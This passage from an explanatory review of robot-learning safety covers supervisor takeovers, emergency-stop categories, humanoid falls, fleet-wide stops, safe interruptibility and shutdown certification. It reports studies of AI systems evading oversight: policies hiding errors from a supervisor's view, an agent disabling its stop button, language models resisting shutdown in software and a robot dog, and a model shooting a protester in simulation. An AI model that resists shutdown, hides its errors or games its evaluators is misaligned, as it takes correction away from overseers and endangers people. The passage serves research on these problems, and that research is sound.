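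People also get worse at watching for rare events over time, and psychologists have known since the 1940s that detection can decline within the first half hour. As a robot improves, its errors become rarer, which makes the supervisor's job more monotonous. Errors that involve no sudden movement are especially easy to miss. If a robot gently puts a knife down near the edge of a table, for example, the task may look successful.

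A training method that treats a lack of intervention as approval reinforces errors the supervisor missed. Expert Intervention Learning, a 2020 method, explicitly assumes that the robot's behaviour is good enough whenever the supervisor doesn't step in. HG-DAgger avoids the problem by training only on the expert's actions. RECAP scores uncorrected movements by their progress towards completing the task, so a quick reach past someone's face could receive a positive label because it saves time.

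Suppose 100 of a robot's 10,000 movements pass too close to someone, and the supervisor corrects 70 of them. The other 30 enter the data as ordinary movements. If training eliminates only the kinds of error the supervisor notices, interventions fall to zero while 30 close passes in every 10,000 movements remain. A falling intervention rate is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone measures the errors independently, for example by reviewing recordings or using distance sensors.

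Penalising takeovers could make this worse, because the policy may learn to avoid the takeover instead of the error. In the earlier example with two routes, the careful route earned an average of 0.80, while the short route completed the task in 95% of runs but touched someone in 10%. Suppose the supervisor can foresee each contact and takes over too late to prevent it, the robot still finishes the task, and each takeover costs 2. The rewards are then

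$$J_{\text{visible}} = 0.95 - 0.10 \times 2 = 0.75, \qquad J_{\text{hidden}} = 0.95 - 0.02 \times 2 = 0.91.$$

The hidden version of the short route blocks the supervisor's view with the robot's arm, so the supervisor notices only a fifth of the dangerous movements. This version touches people as often as the visible one but scores higher than the careful route. The policy can learn to prefer it without understanding supervision, as long as hidden errors score higher during practice. The simulated gripper that blocked the camera to fake a grasp shows that a policy can exploit an evaluator's limited view. But HIL-SERL and RECAP don't penalise takeovers, so their results don't show how often a policy penalised for takeovers would do this. Whether a learning robot would resist interruption is a broader question, discussed later.

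Rescues can distort learning even without a penalty. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success, because the system then overestimates the value of the situations it was in. If an operator always catches the cup before it falls, the robot may not learn how dangerous its grip was.

### One supervisor, several robots

Companies have a strong incentive to let one person supervise many robots. Hoque and colleagues tested this arrangement with ten volunteers, who each supervised three simulated robots fitting rings over pegs. With HG-DAgger, the volunteers watched all three robots continuously. With the other methods, they played a memory card game until a robot signaled for help. SafeDAgger triggers a request for help when it predicts that the person would act differently from the robot, and LazyDAgger modifies this rule to make interventions longer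 but less frequent.

| Method | Interventions per session | Tasks completed per session |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 |

Volunteers also found more matching cards with ThriftyDAgger than with the other two methods that let robots ask for help. They reported less frustration and mental effort with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. This is good evidence that well-chosen requests save attention, but the study was small and measured productivity, not whether someone absorbed in another task could respond to a robot in time to prevent an injury.

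In larger fleets, robots also have to queue for a supervisor's help. Suppose each robot needs help 5% of the time. In a fleet of ten, while the supervisor helps one robot, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine also needs help, even if their problems are independent. With 20 robots, requests fill all of the supervisor's time on average, so any busy period creates a backlog. A shared fault could make the whole fleet need help at once. A delay matters little if a robot is folding laundry, but it could be dangerous if the robot is holding a hot pan above a child.

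### Risks to the person who steps in

An operator with a 3D mouse can correct a robot from outside its reach, but someone who pushes or grabs the robot has to be within it. In two of the incidents described earlier, people tried to grab a moving humanoid, and the robot hit one of them in the nose. Pushing a light arm designed to give way is much safer than grabbing a humanoid, but the arm can still cut someone if it is holding a knife.

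Taking over remotely can also endanger people near the robot if the operator overcorrects or can't see them. In Kelly and colleagues' car experiment, one person taught the policy using an extra steering wheel and pedals, while a separate safety driver monitored the car throughout. A robot learning near bystanders also needs someone whose only job is to keep people safe, because the best time to intervene for teaching may be later than the safest time to stop the robot.

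## Emergency stops and robots that are unsafe when stopped

A person supervising a robot needs a reliable way to stop it. Industrial robots have a manually triggered emergency stop that overrides the robot's other functions. Designers usually assume that a machine without power is safe. This is true of most factory arms, but a humanoid that loses power mid-step falls over.

### From the button to the brakes

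Pressing the red button opens two electrical circuits. Current normally flows through both, so a cut cable has the same effect as pressing the button. An input module compares the two circuits to detect a fault in either one. A safety controller, a computer that constantly checks itself for faults, then opens two contactors, which are heavy-duty switches between the power supply and the motor drives. If one contactor sticks, the other still cuts the power. The motors stop driving the arm, and spring-loaded brakes clamp its joints.

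The robot's main controller, including any VLA model, is not part of this chain, because a stop that depended on it might fail if its software had frozen or was sending bad commands. Engineers can also calculate the failure rate of a chain of a few simple parts. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) cite a reference design from their employer, Siemens, with a calculated rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 15,500 years of continuous use.

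A person triggers an emergency stop with a single action. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* calls it a complementary measure because it does not prevent people from being exposed to the danger. A protective stop is automatic. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of a manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, gives the example of a sensor that detects a person and triggers the stop through a dedicated safety input. In a work cell that Ding and colleagues built for a Unitree G1 humanoid, a light curtain (a row of beams across the open side) triggers the protective stop, and the emergency button is a supplement. After either kind of stop, the robot stays still until someone resets the system.

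The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop:

| Stop category | During the stop | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors cuts out immediately | Power off |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled halt | Power off |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled halt | Power on |

Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, lists only Categories 0 and 1 as suitable for emergency stops. Category 2 leaves the motors able to move the machine again.

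### When cutting the power is dangerous

Ding and colleagues use the term "fail-passive gap" for the mismatch between standards that treat a machine without power as safe and robots that need power to be safe. Their example is a two-legged robot, which balances by constantly adjusting its joints.

Other robots can also be unsafe when stopped. When the power fails, some grippers open and others stay closed, so a robot holding a hot pan over a child may drop the pan or lock its joints and keep holding it there. If an arm has pinned someone against a table, its brakes stop it from pushing harder but also keep the person pinned. A drone that loses power 20 metres up hits the ground at almost 20 m/s.

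In these cases, the arm should back away a little, the drone should land, and the robot with the pan should put it down somewhere safe. These actions all need power and software that can work out what to do, but a conventional emergency stop removes the power and bypasses the software.

### A humanoid carrying a load beside a person

The American company Agility Robotics unveiled the humanoid Digit 5 in September 2026. It weighs 129 kg, stands 1.81 metres tall and can lift 22.7 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Suppose a robot of this size is carrying a full load at 1 m/s past someone a metre away when a supervisor presses the stop button.

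A Category 0 stop makes the robot collapse. If its body and load drop by an average of 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 1,200 joules, compared with 2 joules for the 4 kg arm described earlier. Only part of this energy would reach anyone it hit. The robot could hit anyone within nearly 2 metres, including the person pressing the stop button if the button is on the robot's body.

With a Category 1 stop, the motors stay on while the robot slows down. A robot with one foot in the air generally can't freeze, so it has to finish the step, and braking too hard can topple it. Ding and colleagues measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1 second for the much smaller G1. A robot that slows steadily from 1 m/s to a halt over one second travels another half a metre. The power then goes off, and the robot falls if it is still standing. A Category 1 stop therefore has to end in a posture that needs no power,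 such as sitting.

With a Category 2 stop, the robot stands still with the load in its arms and keeps balancing. This is safe for the person beside it as long as the balancing software, sensors and motors all work. If the supervisor pressed the button because the balancing software was behaving strangely, the stop leaves that software in control.

Ding and colleagues say that their G1's stop "tentatively" resembles Category 1. But the robot remains standing under its own power, which fits the definition of Category 2 better. They leave the classification open until someone verifies how the robot stops and whether its power ever goes off.

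### Predicting whether a stop will work

One remedy is to predict whether the robot can stop safely from its current position. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to do this for a G1 that picks up an object from a conveyor cart and carries it elsewhere. They simulated stops from thousands of moments in the task. In each simulation, a separate fallback controller tried to bring the robot to a standing pose, and the researchers recorded whether the robot fell or hit anything.

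More than a quarter of these stops were unsafe. In most of the failures, the robot stayed upright with its legs still, but its upper body hit something while moving to the standing pose because the fallback controller doesn't account for the surroundings. An arm that can hit a conveyor this way could also hit a person.

On recordings from the physical robot, the network identified 94.1% of unsafe moments but only 70% of safe ones. The researchers checked these answers by simulating the stops. When they raised the friction of the simulated floor, the share of unsafe moments the network identified fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot tripped in ways missing from the network's training data.

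*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) added a choice between stopping upright and falling. One network estimates the probability that the robot will come to rest before it falls. Another estimates danger from the robot's height, tilt and speed. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have indicated that this is safe over the last few readings. Otherwise, it switches its motors to damping, which makes them resist movement as it falls.

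In 179,650 simulated stops from varied human movements, the controller for stopping upright succeeded 96.4% of the time. Success stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and declined between 2 and 3 m/s. The combined rule approved only 3.89% of the stops that would have failed, and 99.78% of the stops it approved succeeded. If these figures describe the same simulated stops, the rule also rejected about a third of the stops that would have succeeded. In those cases the robot would fall when it could have stayed upright, needlessly endangering anyone standing beside it.

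Most research on controlled falling aims to protect the robot. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives repair costs and lost working time as reasons to reduce damage. *SafeFall* (2025) trains a robot to account for the strength of its different parts as it falls. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues taught a G1 humanoid to turn a fall sideways, cushion it with an arm and get up promptly. This lowered the impact forces, but a sideways fall with an arm out could be worse for a person standing on that side. Getting up by itself also conflicts with the rule that a robot must stay still after an emergency stop until someone resets it.

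### Agility's crouching robot

Agility's *Built for the Real World* shows how hard it was to make its humanoid robot Digit stop safely. By the third generation, Digit's only safety function was a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell if communication failed. Later versions had the safety controller on board and used a Category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains. Agility still kept these robots behind barriers.

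Digit 5 is supposed to work without barriers. It uses cameras and other sensors to detect people, and a separate safety controller triggers its response. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* reports that the robot slows down as someone approaches and, if the person keeps coming, stops, sits or switches off its motors. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

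Crouching is a sensible answer to the Category 1 problem. A kneeling robot has a shorter distance to fall, and if the posture is stable without power, the safety controller can then cut the motors. But the robot has to detect the person early enough to get down, and while crouching it is still a heavy machine moving close to them with a load in its arms. The video shows that the robot can crouch, but it is weak evidence that the robot will do so reliably. Agility expects to give customers early access in the first half of 2027, and techAU cautions that the safety claims still have to hold up outside a press rendering.

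### Wheels and wireless stops

A wide, heavy base on wheels avoids much of the problem, because the robot stays upright without power. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes legged humanoids as less predictable and a bigger safety risk near people than similar robots on wheels. But wheels can't climb stairs, and they don't help with the hot pan or the pinned person. A robot that balances on two wheels also falls without power, just as a legged one does.

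A wireless stop lets a supervisor stay out of the robot's reach. In the cell built by Ding and colleagues, the safety controller sends the robot regular messages, and a timer on the robot triggers a stop if none arrives within 192 milliseconds. The researchers broke the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is better than the early Digit, which fell. But 12 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. The cell also measured only 3 by 1.5 metres and had a single wireless access point.

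Ding and colleagues estimate the longest response time after someone crosses the light curtain at about 1.1 seconds, assuming the usual wireless delay. If the delay reaches the 192 milliseconds that the timer allows, the response time rises to nearly 1.3 seconds. A longer response time increases the separation distance described earlier.

### The ISO standard for robots that balance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. According to ISO's proposal, the existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks did not cover the hazards of mobile robots that have to balance actively. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility proposed the standard and now helps to write it. Its involvement brings in practical experience but also gives a manufacturer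 influence over the rules for its own product.

The project was a working draft in June 2025 and has since become a committee draft. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, the committee was still reviewing it in September 2026, and ISO's 89 voting member countries had yet to vote on it. A parallel European version is under way.

The draft applies to legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it does not cover homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. The humanoids that kicked children at public shows would therefore fall outside it because of where they were, and some also because of how they were controlled. A separate second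 part will cover installing these robots in a workplace.

### Stopping a whole fleet

If a software update makes every robot of one model dangerous, the company may want to stop them all at once. Suppose it has 50,000 humanoids in homes and 4% are offline when it sends a stop command. The owners of those 2,000 robots can switch them off if the company can reach them and they know how. Otherwise, technicians have to go to the homes, and 20 technicians who each visit ten homes a day would need ten days to visit all 2,000.

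The stop itself could also hurt people. If a tenth of the connected robots are walking when the command arrives, and 3.6% of those stops fail, as in the simulations by Long and colleagues, about 170 robots fall within a few seconds. The failure rate would be different in real homes, but even a stop that rarely fails on one robot can cause many accidents across a fleet. Some of the robots that stop successfully will leave a stove on or block a doorway.

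With a timer like the one in the work cell, each offline robot would stop when it lost contact. In a home, though, a limit of 192 milliseconds would stop the robot whenever the Wi-Fi faltered, and a regional internet failure would stop every robot in the area. A limit of an hour would avoid most of these stops, but a faulty robot could keep running for up to an hour after going offline.

The permanent connection that Alt and colleagues warn about would also expose the stop command. An attacker with access to the command could make thousands of robots stop or fall at a chosen moment. An attacker who could also send updates could change how the robots behave. The company can reduce the second risk by sending the stop command over a channel that carries no other commands, and by having each robot check a digital signature before it obeys. Requiring two employees to approve a fleet-wide stop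 would make misuse harder but would delay a real emergency stop.

The company could instead command each robot to put down what it is holding and sit, then cut its power 30 seconds later. This would prevent many falls. But if the company is stopping the fleet because the shared model is faulty, that model would control the robots in every home for another 30 seconds. A simple separate controller could make the robot sit, but it could not work out where to put down a hot pan.

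## Whether a learning robot accepts being stopped

An emergency stop cuts the power whatever the robot's policy outputs. But if the robot is still learning, each stop can also change how it behaves later. Stopping a robot halfway through a job prevents it from earning the reward for that job, so training may favour behaviour that leads to fewer stops. Shutdownability means that a robot neither resists nor avoids being stopped.

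### How a stop becomes part of the task

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in, so it earns nothing. If both jobs take equally long, going outside earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. A robot that can't tell from indoors whether it is raining therefore learns to stay inside, even though its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

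This robot only avoids the stop. If it could also disable the button, trips outside would be worth 1 again, and the robot might discover that by trial and error. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a simulated agent on a grid that learns to leave its work, disable the stop button and come back. It earns 9,945 points, slightly less than the maximum. The agent can learn this without a concept of survival, because the detour scores higher than being interrupted.

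Orseau and Armstrong warn that the obvious remedy, deleting the interrupted runs from the training data, is also likely to introduce a bias. Suppose a supervisor stops a robot whenever a fast movement is about to hit someone. If the developers delete those runs, the remaining data contains only fast movements that ended well.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy, so that it doesn't count as part of the task. The robot then follows a mixture of two policies:

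$$\pi_{\text{run}}(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi_{\text{stop}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the robot is learning, and $\pi_{\text{stop}}$ is what it does when interrupted, such as standing still. $I(s)$ is 1 if someone calls for an interruption in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. $\theta_t$ is the probability that the call takes effect at step $t$.

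The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for any $I$ and $\pi_{\text{stop}}$, $\theta_t$ can rise towards 1 while the choices of $\pi$ approach those that would be best if nobody interrupted the robot again. With such a policy, the warehouse robot would still go outside, however often people had carried it back in, and it would have no reason to avoid or seek the button.

Whether a robot has this property depends on a small detail of how it learns. Q-learning stores a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state and updates it after every step:

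$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning, and $r$ and $\gamma$ are the reward and discount factor, as before. The maximum makes the update use the best action in the next state, even if the robot takes a different one. This is off-policy learning, because the robot learns the value of one policy while following another. Sarsa, an on-policy method, replaces the maximum with $Q(s',a')$ for the action $a'$ that the robot actually takes next.

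Suppose each run of the warehouse task ends after one job and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Once outside, the robot can carry a box, worth 1, or stand still, worth 0, and half the time an interruption forces it to stand still. Q-learning gives going outside a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, more than the 0.6 for sorting. Sarsa averages over the actions the robot actually takes, including the forced ones, and gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with Safe Sarsa, a variant that draws the next action $a'$ from the robot's own policy even when an interruption has forced a different action.

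The training log also has to record the action the robot was forced to take. If the log records that the robot chose to carry a box and earned nothing, Q-learning will lower the value of carrying boxes. Recovery RL deliberately logs the proposed action instead of the forced one, so that the robot learns not to propose dangerous actions. When a human supervisor does the stopping, logging the proposed action could teach the robot to avoid the supervisor.

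Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to other ways of overriding an agent and to more learning methods:

| Learning method | Incentives in the long run |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores interruptions |
| Sarsa, updated with the policy's own next action | Ignores interruptions |
| Sarsa, updated with the executed action | Can favour states where interruptions are less likely, for example by hiding from oversight |
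| Evolution strategies and other direct searches for the highest reward | Can do the same, and can also favour actions that avoid triggering an interruption |

Policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a network to make actions that earned more reward more likely, are common in deep reinforcement learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists them as not safely interruptible in their standard form, although a simple modification sometimes fixes this.

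### Where the proof stops applying to robots

The proof for Q-learning assumes that there are finitely many states and that the robot can always get from any state to any other. A stop that makes a humanoid fall and break its arm violates this assumption, because no later action restores the arm. So does a stop that ends learning permanently, such as when the owner sends the robot back to the shop. The proof also requires the robot to try every action in every state infinitely often, which would be dangerous near people. A VLA model doesn't keep a table of states, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

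Another condition is that the probability $\theta_t$ that a press works must stay below 1 during learning. If every press worked from the start, the robot might never learn what happens in the situations where people stop it. Under one schedule covered by the proof, $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\ln t$, a press would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. At ten steps a second, a person who kept pressing after a failure would usually stop the robot a tenth of a second later. Other schedules fail less often, but no engineer would design an emergency stop this way.

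Langlois and Everitt point out that a policy that ignores changes to its actions, such as interruptions, also fails to detect and avoid damage to itself. It might keep choosing a grip that a worn joint can no longer hold. A humanoid that falls whenever someone stops it on the stairs should learn to take a different route, but a safely interruptible one would learn nothing from those falls.

The robot would also learn nothing from a justified stop. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already written the correct reward, so the robot has nothing to learn from an interruption about what people want. The methods in the section on interventions instead assume that a takeover shows the robot what it did wrong. Developers may need both approaches, because a stop for rain shouldn't change what the robot has learned about the task, but a stop because its arm was approaching someone's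 face should.

Scheduled stops are an open problem. A robot that will lose power at 2 a.m. should put down any hot pan it is holding before then, but a policy that acts as if it will never be interrupted would not prepare for the shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this case may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

A robot could instead treat the stop as information about what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is trying to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the act and leaving the person free to stop it.

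Suppose the robot believes that its act is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 0.4.$$

If the robot defers to a perfectly informed person, that person allows the act if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it estimates that the act is probably fine.

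Physical stops can come too late. If this happens with probability $p$, deferring is worth $0.9 - 0.5p$. This is 0.65 when half the stops are late and 0.4 when all of them are, so lateness alone never makes bypassing the person the better choice. But waiting for approval also causes delay, and if the delay lowers the value of deferring by $c$, deferring is better only when $c$ is less than $0.5(1-p)$. If 80% of stops come too late, acting at once is better when the delay lowers the value by more than 0.1.

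### When the person or the robot is wrong

The person may also stop a good act by mistake. If this happens with probability $q$, the value of deferring becomes

$$0.9(1-q) - 0.5p.$$

If every stop comes in time, the robot does better to defer unless the person wrongly stops more than 56% of its good acts. A toddler who presses the button at random half the time lowers the value of deferring to 0.2, so the robot would do better to bypass the toddler. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the similar example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

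This result is worrying for safety because whether the robot defers depends on its estimate of the person, whereas an emergency stop on an industrial machine works for whoever presses it. A robot that wrongly classified a frightened guest as unreliable would have a reason to override a justified stop.

A robot that is certain of its goal has an even weaker incentive to defer. If it is sure that an act is worth +1, it expects 1 from acting and 0.99 from deferring to someone who wrongly stops 1% of good acts, so it expects to do better by preventing the stop. If the robot is wrong, the person has lost the chance to correct it. Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because it then couldn't choose useful acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness becomes steeper as the robot has more options.

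The original analysis of human error also relied on convenient assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removed them and showed that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. A harder limitation is that the game has only one round and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information itself and then decide.

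Philosophers still disagree about how general the problem is. Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if it keeps running will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the proof leaves out the information an agent gets from a shutdown request. An urgent request is evidence that continuing could be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. This is a good reply for agents that care about people's wishes, but a robot rewarded only for clearing tables doesn't. Thorstad is also concerned with existential catastrophe, whereas a robot can injure someone by ignoring an ordinary request to stop.

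Another proposal is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which agents on a small grid learned to collect coins efficiently while choosing at random between shorter and longer runs. He objects that such an agent is equally likely to choose the shorter run no matter how many coins the longer one offers. A robot trained this way could leave a job half done for no reason.

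### The robot dog that sometimes prevented its shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies whether AI stays under human control, published *Technical Report* in February 2026. The report found that a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its shutdown after seeing a person press the stop button. This happened in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. With only ten physical trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The button triggered a shutdown on the model's next action rather than cutting the power, so the model could respond first.

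The main rival explanation is that the instructions were ambiguous. Palisade had earlier reported similar behaviour in a software test, where models solving maths problems learned partway through that their machine was about to shut down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) concluded from Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in that test that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers told the model that complying with the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. In a small replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, clearer instructions reduced the rate of resistance for OpenAI's o4-mini from about 15% to zero in 100 runs.

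Palisade's results fit this explanation only partly. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they were not instructed to allow it. Adding that instruction to the user's message cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. This matters for robots because manufacturers would naturally put their safety rules there.

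Ambiguous instructions are probably the best explanation for most of the software results. They may not explain the robot trials, which Google DeepMind didn't examine. In Palisade's simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common but didn't eliminate it. Even when ambiguity is the cause, a robot in a home can still be dangerous. Someone may tell it to finish clearing the table before the guests arrive and then shout "wait". If it keeps going because it misjudged which instruction mattered more, it can cause the same injury as a robot that is protecting itself.

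Better tests would vary the request and its timing. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recorded task and lets the agent stop, postpone, refuse or check whether the request is genuine. It tests software agents, but researchers could give a robot's planner the same kind of test.

### What a hardware stop leaves open

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it, so people can halt that program no matter what the model produces. Similarly, pressing a robot's hardware stop button halts the robot regardless of how well its model reasons or how strong its incentive to continue is.

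The policy can still affect whether anyone presses the button. Suppose a robot can work in an aisle beside its supervisor, who stops it in 10% of runs, or in a distant aisle where nobody can reach it in time. A completed run earns a reward of 1 in the nearby aisle and 0.95 in the distant one, because the trip takes longer. A stopped run earns 0. The average reward in the nearby aisle is therefore 0.90, so a method that counts stops as part of the task favours the distant aisle. The robot could learn to work where people can't use the emergency stop, even if the stop passes every inspection.

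With a wireless button, a supervisor can stop the robot from a distance but still has to see what it is doing. The robot could also learn to spend more time in situations where people hesitate to stop it, such as when it is holding a hot pan. Engineers can limit these effects by confining the robot to a fixed work area and by not counting a stop as a failed run. Software outside the policy should enforce that area's boundary.

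People also stop robots by standing in their way rather than by pressing a button. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put language models in control of a simulated armed delivery robot. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs and then continued the delivery, while three of the other models never shot anyone. The protester was aggressive, so the model may have been responding to a threat as well as removing an obstacle.

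### Whether VLA policies avoid being stopped

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published case of a VLA policy learning to avoid or resist a stop. The closest evidence concerns policies that fail to stop. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots whose policies had been retrained not to perform a particular task. The original policy began the task, and the retrained one then took over. Some retrained policies didn't turn on a stove when they started from the beginning, but turned it on in every episode when they took over halfway through. Others left their task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

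Liu and colleagues reduced both problems by training the policy to hold still, with its gripper unchanged, at every stage of the prohibited task. After a takeover, the robot completed the prohibited task in 1.3% of episodes, compared with 99.7% for the original policy, and the researchers recorded no drops. It still succeeded at more than 90% of permitted tasks in the two groups with detailed results. The method suits only tasks where holding still is safe, so it wouldn't help a robot holding a hot pan above a child. The experiment had no stop button and no reward for avoiding one, so the failures aren't evidence that the robot resisted being stopped.

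Developers train most VLA models by behaviour cloning, which probably explains the lack of cases. Behaviour cloning has no reward that a stop could reduce, so it creates no direct incentive to avoid being stopped. Reinforcement learning on physical robots could change this. For example, if operators using RECAP log stopped attempts as failures, RECAP's value function could learn to predict worse results wherever people often stop the robot, and training would then discourage movements towards those places. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

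## Testing and certifying a learned controller

A developer would have to rule out many faults before selling a robot that clears tables, including resistance to being stopped. Serious injuries should be so rare that an ordinary test will seldom produce one, so a test without injuries may mean that the robot is safe or only that the test was too short.

### How many hours without an injury

Suppose a robot causes serious harm at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of no harm in $N$ hours is $e^{-\lambda N}$. For 95% confidence, testers look for the highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time:

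$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

By the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a robot causes serious harm less than once per million hours takes about three million hours of operation without such harm.

| Robots in the test | Hours a day each | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 342 years |
| 96, as in the phone-packaging fleet described earlier | 24 | 3.6 years |
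| 1,000 | 8 | 375 days |
| 10,000 | 8 | 38 days |

One serious injury per million hours of operation is not a strict target. At that rate, 50,000 home robots each working two hours a day would seriously injure someone every ten days on average.

A robot that meets the target can also fail the test. If its true injury rate is half the target, it has only a 22% chance of completing three million hours without an injury. After a single injury, the testers would need 4.7 million hours in total to support the same claim.

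The calculation treats all hours alike. If a toddler is in the room for one hour in every thousand, three million hours include 3,000 with a toddler. A clean record then shows only that the robot harms someone less than once per thousand hours with a toddler present.

Updating the policy also restarts the count of test hours, at least in part, because the earlier hours were run on a different network. A company that retrained its model every month would need about 4,200 robots running day and night to collect three million hours for each version. If the test takes place in real homes, the people who live there are exposed to the risk the test is meant to measure.

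### Simulators, world models and physical trials

With enough computers, a developer could run three million simulated hours in a few weeks. But because of the sim-to-real gap, a test with no harmful events would only put an upper bound on the rate of harm inside the simulator.

Physics simulators calculate movement from equations, which helps with tasks that involve a lot of contact, such as fitting a peg into a hole. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) points out that these simulators are hard to tune and model soft objects, liquids and people poorly. Making the simulated camera images realistic enough can take months. But success rates in SimplerEnv, a 2024 set of simulated scenes matched closely to physical ones, correlated strongly with physical success rates. Scores on standard benchmarks such as LIBERO are a poorer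 guide, as described earlier.

A learned world model does not need equations or 3D models of each object. Choromanski and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned the company's video generator, Veo 2, on robot recordings. The resulting model uses the current images and the robot's planned positions to generate what four cameras would see next. The policy responds to those images as if they were real, and the loop continues for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

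The researchers compared the world model's predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials of a two-armed robot, using eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy and five tasks. In familiar scenes, the world model ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low.

To measure ranking errors, they used the mean maximum rank violation:

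$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{prediction puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}].$$

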